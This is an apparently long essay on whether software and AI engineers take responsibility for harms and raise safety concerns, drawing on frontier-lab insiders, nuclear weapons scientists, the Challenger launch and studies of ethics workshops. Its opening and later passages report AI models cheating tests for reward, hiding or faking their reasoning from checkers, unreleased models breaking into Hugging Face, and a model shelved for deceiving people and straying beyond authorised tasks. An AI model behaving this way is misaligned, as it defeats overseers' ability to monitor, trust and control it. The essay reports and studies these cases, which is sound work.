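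The sources gave two main reasons. Companies train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models find more ways to earn the reward by cheating. Researchers had also relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version for the people checking it. One researcher expected that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

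Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would choose profit over safety and no longer understood how serious the risks were. This seems to conflict with Marks's remark that senior employees worry more, but both could be true if he meant senior researchers and the insiders meant the people who run the business. The report can't show how many employees hold these views, since its sources may have talked to a reporter because they were unusually alarmed.

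If the sources are right, they weaken several arguments for building frontier models. A careful company is not much safer than a careless one if neither can control its models. Safety researchers have had years of access to the best models and have evidently not yet learned how to control them, though they might know even less without that access.

One proposal in the debate was to keep future models inside the companies. The public would lose some of the benefits and still bear some of the risk. The models that hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, were unreleased. Anthropic made a similar point in its reply to Mills: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements, which could slow its releases.

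### A comparison with nuclear weapons scientists

Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who had campaigned against nuclear weapons, studied the people who designed them. He did fieldwork in the late 1980s around the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which he described in *Nuclear Rites* (1996). He could not watch the secret work, so he got to know the scientists in places such as their homes and churches.

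Gusterson found that the nuclear weapons scientists he studied had considered the moral question. Their politics varied, and some were liberals. Most believed in deterrence, the idea that nuclear weapons prevent war because each side fears the other's, so they could see building weapons as a way to prevent their use. He argued that newcomers learned this belief through life at the laboratory, which also kept it strong. Nuclear tests helped because they were rituals as well as sources of data. Scientists experienced their own mastery of the weapons during tests, and this made deterrence feel reliable.

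People at frontier labs, like those at the lab Gusterson studied, treat a terrible danger as the reason for their work, point to a rival who would be worse, and spend their time with colleagues who think the same way. Transformer describes AI safety researchers in the Bay Area whose friends, partners and housemates work in the same small field. Gusterson's study suggests that such a community can make an argument feel more certain than it is, even when everyone in it is sincere.

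The comparison fails in other respects. Livermore's scientists hoped that nobody would use their weapons, whereas AI companies sell their models and want people to use them every day. The scientists also trusted their control over the bomb, which successful tests confirmed, and a bomb cannot detect that it is being tested. Kaplan's researchers describe their systems as beyond control, so they lack the confidence that Gusterson thought was essential to the weapons scientists' peace of mind.

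Unlike the frontier labs, Livermore built weapons for an elected government, which could order it to stop. Part of Coxon's objection was that private companies should not be deciding alone whether to develop superintelligence. The frontier labs also have much closer ties to their rivals. No Livermore physicist could have moved to a Soviet weapons laboratory, but Coxon went from OpenAI to Anthropic, whose founders had also left OpenAI. Former colleagues ought to find it easier to agree on limits than the two sides in the Cold War did, although competition for investors and customers may prevent it.

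### Whether the mission widens responsibility

A sense of mission clearly widens responsibility in one way. Many engineers in earlier studies thought no further than the next person in the supply chain, while Hubinger and Marks think about everyone alive. They also accept a duty to prevent future harm, when it would be easy to wait and see.

Concern about AI safety can also narrow responsibility to one technical problem. An engineer might do excellent work to ensure that a model follows its instructions, and give no thought to a landlord who instructs it to reject tenants from a poor district. The model would be working well by the usual technical standard. This is the same technical-social divide, but it is harder to notice here because the technical problem is itself a moral cause.

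Some evidence suggests that the field draws its boundaries this way. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that the simplest definition of the field, any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, does not match how safety researchers and organisations talk about their work. Ahmed and colleagues note that people often contrast the safety community with the "AI ethics" community, which focuses on well-documented harms of present systems.

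Someone who works on preventing extinction can reasonably leave biased loan decisions to a colleague, as long as that colleague exists and has some power. The greater risk is that people use the mission to excuse other harms. A discriminatory product or a million lost jobs can look acceptable compared with the survival of humanity, and the people harmed are seldom the ones who make the comparison.

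A researcher may feel responsible for all of humanity without being accountable to any particular person. Sun points out that when factories brought in new machines in the twentieth century, unions could often bargain over the terms. Most office workers have no union, and hardly anyone outside the industry knows someone at a lab to complain to. The employees who signed the July letter wanted at least some accountability, since they asked the US government to regulate the companies they work for.

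## Whether engineers raise safety concerns at work

The employees who signed the July letter took their worries to the government, but most safety concerns start when one engineer notices something wrong and wonders whether to mention it. For example, an engineer might find that a hospital's translation software sometimes drops the word "not" from instructions about medicines. The software will change only if the engineer thinks the problem is their business, tells someone, and reaches a person who can delay the release and thinks the fix is worth missing a deadline.

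A concern can fail at any of these points, and patients get the same faulty software each time, but how to prevent this depends on where the concern failed. Teaching engineers to notice more problems does little good at a company where managers ignore the problems engineers already report.

### One engineer, two concerns

*It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) follows engineers' concerns further than most studies. Between May and August 2022, the researchers asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they worked on or declined to work on. They received 115 survey responses and interviewed 21 of the respondents. They did not limit the study to AI, but most of the interviewees were building "smart" machines of some kind.

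In the survey, 17 respondents worried about military uses of their work, 14 about privacy, 13 about advertising and 11 about surveillance. Five had concerns about navigation software for autonomous drones. Another respondent's company collected customers' locations although its product did not use them. The survey sought out people with concerns, so these counts don't show how common such concerns are. They also leave out anyone who saw a problem but didn't think of it as an ethical one.

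Concerns were harder to resolve when they threatened the organisation's goals. In an easier case, an interviewee working on simulations of construction cranes reported a possible safety problem. Several well-publicised crane accidents had made everyone nervous, so the company investigated and found a data entry error.

On another project he had to write a feature that rounded down the GPS coordinates of properties before checking whether they qualified for insurance. He had lost belongings in a flood himself, and he thought the rounding would wrongly deny some people cover. He suggested that the program return "maybe" for properties near a boundary, so that someone could check them. The client told him she did not care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he quit.

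This engineer noticed both problems, thought both were his responsibility, and raised both. The main difference was that the company wanted the first problem fixed, while the client did not want to hear about the second. This is only his account, but a narrow sense of responsibility can't explain the difference.

Some concerns are too large for engineers to raise. An engineer who worked on fraud prevention at a payday lender had no objection to that task but objected to payday lending itself. "It's not really a concern you can raise," he said. Telling the founders would have meant asking them to close the company.

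Engineers who did persuade their managers often appealed to something the managers already cared about. One machine learning researcher worried that software for identifying people from their faces would be useful for surveillance. He persuaded his managers to instead build software that checks whether two pictures show the same person, partly by arguing that the team was too small for the harder task. That argument will stop working if the company hires more people.

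An engineer working on hospital software believed that a rushed update would endanger patients. He told his manager that he would not do it and that the manager could write him up or fire him. His refusal led management to reconsider whether the update was necessary.

Others resisted quietly, including the team asked to track garment workers. One respondent, whose employer wanted to get around spam filters, deliberately wrote poor code. Resigning had mixed results. One company hired someone else, while another engineer's client cancelled the project after he left.

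### What speaking up can cost

Many of the engineers in Widder and colleagues' study said money affected whether they acted on their concerns. One found it easier to act because he had inherited a life insurance payment and no longer needed his salary. Another described the position of Indian engineers on American work visas, who may have to leave the country if they lose a job and cannot quickly find another. After one interviewee raised a concern, a director told them that the aid sector was small and that their career in it was more or less over.

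Raising a concern also made some people ill. The engineer who objected to the insurance feature left more than one job over ethical concerns and recalled vomiting in the car park before work. These accounts fit those of the ethics staff who feared for their careers, and Vlasceanu's remark that engineers who raise concerns suffer professionally.

A friendly workplace can make it easier or harder to object. Several respondents said trust and easy access to executives had helped them speak up, but others found it harder to object because they liked their boss. One interviewee found objecting easier when he worked remotely, because he cared less about his manager's opinion.

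A doctoral dissertation at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, based on fieldwork and interviews with 28 AI technologists, argues that people who promote responsible AI carry a diffuse stigma because technology companies value technical rationality and these people often rely on other kinds of knowledge. It also argues that they choose their words carefully to manage this stigma. An engineer without figures to cite might keep quiet to avoid looking foolish, even without fearing for their job.

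The dissertation also finds that the way companies are organised hides much of the effort that goes into responsible AI. Recognising this work may help less than expected if people then have to spend more effort describing it in the company's formal terms. Because these technologists were already promoting responsible AI, the study provides little evidence about engineers who never try to do so.

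Some of the developers Griffin interviewed said they would raise concerns but did not know whom to tell. Engineers may also be unable to speak outside the company. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that Google DeepMind employees in London are increasingly frustrated by legally binding limits on what they can say.

### The 82 per cent survey

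An October 2026 survey seemed to show that most AI workers have stayed silent about a concern at work. In *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, Mousicos (2026) reports that 82 per cent had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting, and 54 per cent had done so more than once. Asked why, 42 per cent mentioned fear of being blacklisted by the industry and 40 per cent mentioned fear of losing equity.

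Mousicos paraphrases the question as covering concerns about "safety, capability, or accuracy" that people did not raise because speaking up felt professionally risky, but the headline mentions only safety. The 82 per cent would therefore include a worker who once kept quiet about an exaggerated performance figure, or one who raised nine concerns and withheld one.

Movchan Agency, a British public relations firm, sponsored the survey. Such firms are paid to get press coverage, and a striking percentage is a good way to get it. In July, *A PR Firm Is Using Fake Publicists With AI-Generated Headshots* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) had revealed that the agency was contacting journalists under the names of nonexistent publicists.

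The agency's founder, Nadya Movchan, said it had temporarily used ready-made email accounts that came with names and pictures. But Tech.eu's *When AI starts pretending to be your PR team, it's a problem* (2026) reports that journalists found such messages from 2025. The article's writer had also received plenty of genuine pitches from the agency over the years, and the fake publicists don't prove that the survey was fake. But readers have to trust the survey's sponsor about who answered and how, and its recent use of fake publicists makes that harder.

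The 82 per cent figure is hard to interpret without knowing the number of respondents, the exact wording of the question, and how the agency found and defined "AI workers". It is not a reliable estimate for the industry. Even a perfect sample would not show how much silence comes from fear, because the question, as reported, counts only people who kept quiet for that reason. It leaves out, for example, an engineer who said nothing because accuracy was another team's job.

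*Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) describes a government-commissioned report which claimed that workers at some leading AI companies had significant concerns about safety. This does not show whether they raised those concerns at work, because people can tell an outside investigator about a worry they have never mentioned to a manager.

### Safety culture and the *Challenger* launch

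An organisation's safety culture is the set of shared habits and expectations that determine whether its people notice, report and act on danger. Nuclear safety experts introduced the term after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986. The best-known study of how such habits go wrong is about the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* the same year.

The space shuttle's booster rockets came in segments, and rubber rings sealed the joints against hot gas. The engineers had designed the joints so that the gas would not damage the rings. When they found damage after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, they investigated, calculated that a ring could lose even more material and still seal the joint, and accepted the risk. They treated later damage similarly.

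In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Diane Vaughan uses the term "normalisation of deviance" for the way people gradually come to accept departures from their own original standard, through a series of decisions that each follow the rules and seem reasonable at the time. On her account, the disaster did not require anyone to ignore a warning or knowingly gamble with the crew's lives.

On the evening before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, objected on a conference call that the weather was too cold. They recommended waiting until it was at least 53°F (12°C), the temperature on the coldest earlier launch. NASA managers challenged their evidence, which was incomplete and included a damaged O-ring from a launch on a warm day. Thiokol's managers then withdrew the recommendation. The next morning *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds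 after lift-off, and all seven crew members died.

The Thiokol engineers thought the joints were their responsibility, and they used the channel they had to raise their objection with NASA. In Vaughan's view, they were overruled largely because everyone, including the engineers, expected a technical objection to be backed by numbers. The presidential commission on the accident put more weight on commercial pressure, concluding that Thiokol's managers changed their position to accommodate a major customer. Both explanations may be right, since a manager under pressure from a customer will find it easier to dismiss an objection that looks weak.

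Something similar could easily happen with the hospital's translation software. Suppose the team finds that one version drops the word "not" once in 5,000 sentences, and releases it because the fault is rare. Nobody complains. The next version drops it once in 4,000 sentences, and the team releases that too because the rate is close to the last one. Each time, the team compares the software with the previous release rather than with what a hospital would have accepted at the start.

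### Borrowing from safety engineering

Engineers are less likely to stay silent about safety concerns if someone asks them, at a set time, how their system could fail. Safety engineers have done this for decades. In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) asked 30 people at six companies what they thought of using two such methods for machine learning.

In Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), a team lists everything a system has to do and how each function could fail. It scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for how often it is likely to occur and for how hard it is to detect. Multiplying the three scores gives a priority number. (Rismani and colleagues describe the detection scale the other way round, which would make easily detected faults look more dangerous.) With invented scores for the translation software, the result might be:

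| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Difficulty of detection | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops "not" from an instruction | 9 | 3 | 8 | 216 |
| Displays an accent wrongly | 2 | 9 | 2 | 36 |

The team would work on the missing "not" first, although it happens less often. Raising it in this exercise takes less courage than interrupting a launch meeting, because the engineer is only answering a question.

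System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts with a diagram of who or what controls each part of a system, and what information comes back to them. Analysts then consider what would happen if an instruction were missing, wrong or badly timed. If they included the company itself in the diagram, a manager who can delay a release but never hears from the engineers would show up as a fault in the system.

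Rismani and colleagues conclude that both methods could usefully structure work on social and ethical risks, but that the industry's fast pace would make them hard to adopt. They also cite Martelaro and colleagues' study of eight practitioners, which found that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily support machine learning and that teams had little incentive to use them.

The interviews are weaker evidence about ordinary engineers. All 30 participants worked on ethical risks in some way, and only two were engineers. They gave their first impressions of the methods, so the study can't show whether FMEA brings out concerns that people would otherwise keep to themselves. People can also manipulate the scores, for example by understating the severity of a failure so that they can launch on schedule.

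### Can procedure replace courage?

In September 2026, in a recent test of formal procedure at a frontier lab, OpenAI chose not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Reuters (September 2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the model fell short in alignment tests. It reportedly deceived people more and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

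Later that month OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that the company require structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). OpenAI aspired to make these documents safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a model needed one review before moving from research to use by staff and another before public release.

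Some of the new safeguards don't depend on anyone raising a concern. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) reports that training takes place without an internet connection, and that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

A required review can change a company's default from releasing a model unless somebody objects to holding it until somebody approves it. An engineer who finds a bad test result can then report it as a matter of routine, and nobody has to be the person who stopped the launch. Dave, one of the ethics staff Ali and colleagues interviewed, left his job to avoid being that person.

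But NASA had formal procedures too. It listed the booster joint as a part whose failure could destroy the shuttle, and after serious damage in 1985 it placed a constraint on further launches. It then waived the constraint for every flight through *Challenger*'s last. A review protects people only if the company sometimes accepts an unwelcome result, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. Whether OpenAI will keep doing so depends partly on whether it sets the standard before seeing the results.

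Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommended safeguards, but the company's leaders could reject its recommendations, subject to oversight by a committee of the board. The people who decide on safeguards may therefore also be the ones who worry about losing to a competitor. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August.

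Reviews also need experts who are independent enough to give bad news. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a dispute over whether OpenAI still had such a group. The *Financial Times* reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI said the team still existed.

OpenAI's formal process for severe risks was also limited in coverage. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, applied the process to released models, but to internal ones only in some cases. The new review before staff use a model appears to close part of that gap. By then the need for it was clear, because unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face.

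In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited that break-in as one of two signs of growing risk. The other was early evidence, found in testing before release, that a coming model might be dangerously good at hacking. The company learned of the first danger through an accident.

Formal tests cover only problems that someone has thought of. An engineer who notices something odd outside the tests, or suspects that a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, still has to decide whether to say so. The GPT-6.1 Astra decision shows that safety results can delay a planned launch at a leading company, but not whether the results were enough by themselves or somebody had to argue for the delay.

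### Beliefs, fear and incentives

Engineers' beliefs about their job seem to matter most before anyone speaks, and incentives matter most afterwards:

| Where the concern stops | Evidence | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody treats the problem as theirs | Lee and colleagues' observer heard no ethical discussion in an open, talkative laboratory | Beliefs about the job |
| An engineer notices but keeps quiet | Engineers described the effect of debts, visas and blacklists | Fear |
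| An engineer has nobody to tell | Nine of Griffin's 40 developers said there was nowhere to go | No channel |
| A manager or client refuses | The client rejected the change to the insurance feature | Incentives |

Each study can find only some of these causes because researchers chose whom and what to study. Widder and colleagues recruited people who already had ethical concerns, so they were bound to hear more about fear and incentives than about engineers who think ethics is someone else's job. They conclude that engineers need power more than help in spotting problems. This is convincing for the people they studied but may not hold for the colleagues who ignored the survey.

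The evidence that engineers stay silent because of their beliefs is inconclusive. Fear is an unlikely explanation for the silence in Lee and colleagues' laboratory, but observation alone could not reveal the reason. The machine translation engineer in Widder and Nafus's study recognized the problem of bias and explained why he thought it was not his to solve. His account is better evidence that a belief can keep an engineer from raising a concern, but he may also have known that his employer would not welcome it.

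Pressure can also change what engineers believe. One of Widder and colleagues' interviewees said that people with families or medical conditions to think about can talk themselves into believing they have no choice. An engineer who has done this will sincerely tell a researcher that the decision was someone else's to make.

The engineer who lost the argument over the insurance feature became cynical. In later jobs he tried not to get too involved, so that he could leave easily if someone asked him to do something unethical. A researcher who first met him then might have concluded that he had never felt responsible for what his software did.

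## Workshops, stories and teaching meant to change engineers' views

Engineers who keep quiet because they fear losing their jobs need protection more than persuasion. Others keep quiet because they think harm is someone else's responsibility, and teaching might change their minds. Researchers have tried methods ranging from showing engineers a page of principles to placing social scientists in their laboratories for months. Most studies measured what people said or wrote during the exercise, and very few looked at what they built afterwards.

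### Codes and courses

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, has had a code of ethics since 1972 and intends it to guide decisions. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether it does. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 experienced American developers to imagine they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The others read that it was based on the ACM code, saw a short version and could open the full text.

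Everyone then read 11 short cases, such as one about whether to take unfinished code home on a personal drive, and for each picked one of two actions or said they were unsure. Seeing the code of ethics made no statistically detectable difference to any of the answers, among students or professionals.

This is weaker evidence against codes than it seems. The comparison group had also read that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment compared the code with a general reminder. It could also have missed a moderate effect. In one case about intellectual property, 71 per cent of the professionals who saw the code chose the first option, against 50 per cent of those who did not, but the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of cases. The experiment also measured only what participants said they would do, minutes after reading the code.

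One case resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in diesel cars cut pollution only when it detected an official inspection. Afterwards, participants could say whether any case reminded them of something in the news. None of the 19 students who mentioned Volkswagen would have built the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44 students. McNamara and colleagues suggest that reminding developers of notorious cases may work better than giving them a code of ethics. But the students who remembered the scandal may already have cared more about ethics. Only one professional mentioned it, and the response counts imply that 42 of the 105 professionals would have built the software.

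A university course lasts much longer than a questionnaire, but its effects are harder to test. In Frye and Streiner's survey, concern for the public was higher among respondents who had been taught ethics within a technical course, but not among those who had taken a separate ethics course. The survey could not show whether the teaching caused the difference.

Interviews with working engineers also suggest that separate courses have little influence. Lange and colleagues, who ran ethics workshops at Google, found that participants who had taken abstract ethics training at work or a philosophy course at college often doubted that philosophy was relevant to their jobs.

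A department could test its teaching by adding ethics to the programming assignments of randomly chosen classes. A year later, in a different course, it could give all the students a dataset with a serious problem, such as missing records for older patients, without telling them about it. If more students from the ethics classes pointed out the problem, the teaching would have changed how they work as well as how they answer surveys.

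### Data scientists who saw nothing to report

For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with an organisation that wanted all its teams to adopt responsible AI. In 2023 they spent about 22 hours observing meetings of the governance team and of project teams, as well as sessions in which a member of the governance team worked with a data scientist. They also interviewed people from both groups. They had planned to improve the organisation's templates and checklists, but found that the data scientists mostly ignored these documents.

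The governance team wrote step-by-step instructions, coached people and checked on their progress. Even so, one data scientist completed only the part of a design template on data sources, which she needed for her own task, and skipped the parts on fairness and validation. A developer said she would use the assessment templates only if she had to. One team filled them in after the work was done, to show clients that it had complied. Responsible AI came up only once, in passing, in the project meetings that the governance team attended. When the researchers asked one data scientist about possible concerns, the data scientist immediately replied that "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project."

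Nahar and colleagues suspect that news coverage is partly to blame. People who have mostly read about racist and sexist algorithms may see no ethical problems in a project that involves neither race nor gender, even if it could leak private data or injure someone.

The researchers saw only meetings and working sessions at one organisation, and were not allowed to record them. Engineers may have discussed possible harms elsewhere, or in technical language. But these data scientists had not volunteered out of an interest in ethics, which makes them more typical than most participants in this literature. They were also dismissive in front of visitors who had come to study responsible AI, even though a longer answer would have been more polite.

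### Surprising stories about an engineer's own project

The researchers then looked for a way to interest non-champions like these. They drew on the idea from adult education research that people re-examine a belief when they meet something that does not fit it, and on marketing advice about what makes a message memorable. They call the result "sticky stories", invented accounts of harm that are meant to be concrete, severe, surprising, varied and relevant to the reader's own work.

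In one story, a company uses AI to decide which lifts to repair first. The system learns that hardly anyone uses the accessible lift, because only one employee needs it, and keeps postponing its repairs. The lift breaks down and traps him for hours.

A language model writes the stories from a description of the engineer's project. It lists people the project could affect, including some the engineer would probably not think of, and combines them with different types of harm. It then rewrites the results to make them less predictable and picks the two most severe.

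Nahar and colleagues tested the stories on 29 practitioners. To avoid attracting only people who already cared about the subject, they advertised a study about evaluating machine learning and screened out applicants with a strong interest in responsible AI. Each participant did two tasks, both of which involved listing ways that their own system might treat people unfairly and how to prevent this. Nobody had stories for the first task. For the second, the researchers gave some participants, chosen at random, two sticky stories. The others got two ordinary stories of similar length, which a language model had written from a simple instruction. The averages were:

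| | Ordinary stories | Sticky stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on first task (no stories) | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes on second task (with stories) | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Categories of harm found in first task | 1.23 | 0.81 |
| New categories found in second task | 0.31 | 1.38 |

People with sticky stories spent 16.6 minutes identifying harms, twice the 8.3 minutes spent by people with ordinary stories, although the paper's introduction says they spent ten times more. The ratio is that much larger only for the time each group added to its first task, which was 11.2 minutes with sticky stories and 0.8 with ordinary ones. Some of the added time went on reading, since participants could ask for more stories, and one person spent 31 minutes working through five.

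The paper also reports that the group with sticky stories found five times as many new categories of harm, though its averages put the figure at about 4.5 times. But that group had found fewer categories in the first task, so it had more left to find. Across both tasks, it found about 2.2 categories per person, compared with 1.5 for the other group. The differences in the second task remained clear after the researchers adjusted for results in the first, so the stories seem to have helped, but less than the headline figures suggest.

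Several participants given ordinary stories skimmed them, and one asked if they could copy a story into the form as an answer. Participants given sticky stories more often expressed surprise or compared the story with something that had happened at work.

A developer of code-generating software said about responsible AI, "I don't really believe in it, to be honest," and spent two minutes on the first task without listing a harm. The developer found one of the stories implausible but then realised that the software might work worse on code written by people who don't use English. Until then, the developer had thought of such faults as "just tool issues". Some engineers may already know about a problem without thinking of it as an ethical one, so a story may mainly change how they classify it.

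Only two of the 29 participants openly rejected responsible AI, and both received sticky stories, so the study can't show how such people respond to ordinary ones. Another nine knew little about the subject but were eager to learn. Five turned out to be champions of responsible AI despite the screening, and the kind of story made little difference to them.

### What happened after the session

Two months after each session, the researchers emailed participants to ask whether they had changed anything. They had emailed 25 people by the time they submitted the paper, and nine replied. The six who had read sticky stories mostly described specific changes, such as recruiting a wider range of people for data collection or checking labels more strictly. One said their team had rewritten its terms and conditions to describe its safeguards. The three who had read ordinary stories reported less. One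 had changed nothing, one meant to use AI "more responsibly", and one had plans and had talked to the company's responsible AI team.

This evidence is encouraging but weak. People who had changed something were probably more likely to reply than people who had forgotten the session, and the 16 who did not reply may have changed nothing. Nobody checked whether the replies were accurate.

The session also differed from ordinary work because participants received a $35 gift card, sat with a researcher and had no manager waiting for the result. The experiment shows that stories can help people recognise harms, but it does not show that they later report those harms to a manager or remove them from a product.

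Invented stories may also stop surprising engineers after repeated use. Nahar and colleagues found that practitioners had already stopped paying attention to familiar stories of biased algorithms. They suggest building the invented stories into forms that teams already complete, but they tested only a single session.

Choosing the most severe stories can also lead a team to work on a dramatic accident that will almost certainly never happen and neglect a common fault that wastes ten minutes of every customer's day. In a separate comparison, done mostly by a language model, 89 per cent of the sticky stories counted as relevant to the system in question, compared with 98 per cent of the ordinary ones.

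### A card game about what could go wrong

Engineers who recognise a harm may still not feel free to mention it to colleagues. In *Power and Play*, Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024) studied "license to critique", their term for how free people feel to raise ethical objections, including ones that no company checklist covers. They recruited 16 people from four existing teams: two at an American technology company, one at a European streaming company, and a group of activists who campaign about policing and prison technology.

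Each team played a game called *What Could Go Wrong?* for 90 minutes. One card names a product, such as autonomous food delivery, and the players add cards such as "blind user" or "locusts" and discuss what might happen. The researchers then interviewed 15 of the 16 players about how the game compared with discussions of ethics at work.

Players said that people at work dismissed many objections as out of "scope". One recalled someone raising the effect of large language models on the climate, and said this was "falling on deaf ears" because management had already told staff to use the models. A woman whose colleagues found her too negative had begun to save her disagreement for the subjects she cared about most. During the game, another player was willing to discuss the surveillance software on company laptops, but wouldn't have done so with managers in the room.

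The game made it easier to talk. The random cards took people away from their usual subjects, and nobody had to defend a project. One man told his teammates for the first time that he had once worked on a robot that killed its operator, even though they worked with physical machines and often discussed safety.

Widder and colleagues doubt that such conversations lead directly to changes in products. One player, who had experience of ethics training based on hypothetical cases, said that people "become more defensive" as soon as the conversation turns to their own projects. The game may have an indirect use, because players learned which colleagues shared their concerns. One said it showed her "who my allies are in this fight". The researchers did not follow the teams to see whether these allies later acted together. All four teams had already discussed AI ethics before playing, and one team's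 job was to review products for ethical problems.

The players spoke freely because the game was not about their projects, but the sticky stories held people's attention because they were about their own work. The difference may be that Nahar and colleagues' participants sat with an outside researcher, so they could criticise their own systems without embarrassing anyone. Neither study tested it, but a company could let engineers read stories about their system in private and write down their reactions, then collect these without names for the team to discuss.

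### Moral imagination workshops at Google

Lange and colleagues tried to get whole teams to discuss their real projects. Between 2019 and 2025 they held more than 70 "moral imagination" workshops for about 1,000 people at Google. The workshops challenged the technical-social divide, mainly by trying to persuade teams that their job included responsibility for the ethical and social side of their work. Attendance was voluntary, and most workshops took a day or two.

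Before each workshop, the facilitators talked to whoever had requested it and wrote a story set in the future in which the team's technology raises ethical problems. In the workshop, participants played people such as users, regulators or someone trying to misuse the product. They then discussed which values were at stake, whose interests the product affected, what the team's responsibilities were and what remained uncertain. Finally, they wrote "Responsibility Objectives", which were specific tasks to add to the team's existing planning documents.

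For example, a team that makes translation software for hospitals might have someone play a patient who receives the wrong instructions for a medicine. The team's objective could be to test a thousand such instructions before the next release.

Lange and colleagues argue that a workshop works only if engineers think it deserves to be taken seriously, which they call "epistemic trust". They divide this trust into five dimensions and list 24 ways in which workshops lost it. Some examples are:

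| Dimension | What it requires | How a workshop could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The discussion is about the team's own work | The story was so far in the future that engineers did not recognise their technology |
| Inclusivity | Everyone can speak and disagree | A senior manager took over and junior staff fell silent |
| Agency | Participants treat the problem as theirs | Engineers said that "legal would need to weigh in" |
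| Authority | The facilitators are credible | A facilitator got a fact about the system wrong and engineers lost interest |
| Alignment | Ethics fits in with the team's goals and plans | A team close to a launch put off the discussion |

Facilitators could sometimes rescue a workshop. When the senior manager took over, the facilitators asked everyone to write down answers before speaking and invited junior engineers by name to contribute. By the afternoon the junior engineers were challenging him. In the workshop where a facilitator had made a technical error, a colleague who knew the subject better admitted the mistake and explained why the ethical point still held.

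Four of the 24 failures arose when the solution to one problem caused another. Calling on quiet people could produce reluctant, one-line answers. A facilitator with a strong technical background won engineers' respect more easily, but was also more likely to accept their view of the problem. Showing that ethics is good for the product made engineers more willing to take part, but could also make it harder to say the product was a bad idea.

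Engineers sometimes passed responsibility to lawyers, managers or users, even though their teams had chosen to attend. They may have been right that the final decision belonged to someone else. The facilitators recommend responding by bringing the discussion back to what the team can influence, which broadly fits Suchman's idea of located accountability. For example, an engineer who can't decide whether a hospital buys the software can still test it on medicines.

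### What the workshops achieved

Lange and colleagues analysed planning documents, facilitators' notes, interviews with facilitators and some participants, and field notes from ten workshops. They did not formally measure results, but where they could, they checked what teams did later, though not systematically. All seven researchers did the work while at Google and had developed the programme they describe. They call their conclusions hypotheses and acknowledge that facilitators may have judged their own work too kindly.

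The best sign of a lasting effect is that when teams put specific objectives into their planning documents, the subject tended to come up again in later project discussions. Workshops that ended in general conversation usually had little noticeable effect later. Writing objectives down may have helped, but teams already committed to ethics were probably also more willing to do so. The paper does not report how many of the objectives teams carried out.

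In one case, a company reorganisation changed a project soon after the workshop, and the team eventually shelved its objectives. But the team had also made a presentation and an internal website about the ethical questions, and these kept the discussion going among other teams after the objectives were shelved.

Facilitators also invited teams to ask whether they should pursue a project at all, but no team drops a project in the five episodes the paper describes in detail. In the most substantial change, a team found that its plan to expand its system conflicted with fairness, and it revised its objectives for the next stage of development.

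The engineers least interested in ethics, like the dismissive data scientists in Nahar and colleagues' study, probably never attended the two days of role-play. But voluntary attendance makes the list of failures more useful, because workshops that went wrong with willing teams would probably go worse with unwilling ones. The facilitators also had less reason to exaggerate their failures than their successes.

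### Social scientists in the laboratory

An important decision can easily fall outside a two-day workshop. Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR) places a social scientist or humanities scholar in a laboratory, typically for weeks or months, to ask researchers about their decisions as they make them. According to Lange and colleagues, studies of STIR have documented "modulations", which are changes in what researchers consider or do as a result of these conversations.

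Suppose the visitor asks a machine learning team why it is about to delete incomplete patient records. The team checks, finds that most of the records come from one poor district, and keeps them. This would be better evidence than a survey answer because the team changed the data. But researchers often revise their plans, so someone would have to show that the team would have deleted the records without the visitor. Lange and colleagues chose workshops partly because companies may find such long visits impractical.

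Laboratories also differ in how welcome social scientists are. One of the computer scientists whom Fahimi and colleagues interviewed had made it his job to bring them into his research. In several other laboratories, contact with social scientists was superficial, and researchers heard about users mainly from civil society organisations.

*'We have opened a can of worms'* (2024) describes a closer partnership at a British university. For about eight months, social scientists met regularly with two data scientists who were building a tool to detect misinformation on social media. In this "collaborative ethnography", the data scientists helped analyse their own work by explaining each step, drawing diagrams with the social scientists and correcting drafts of a joint paper.

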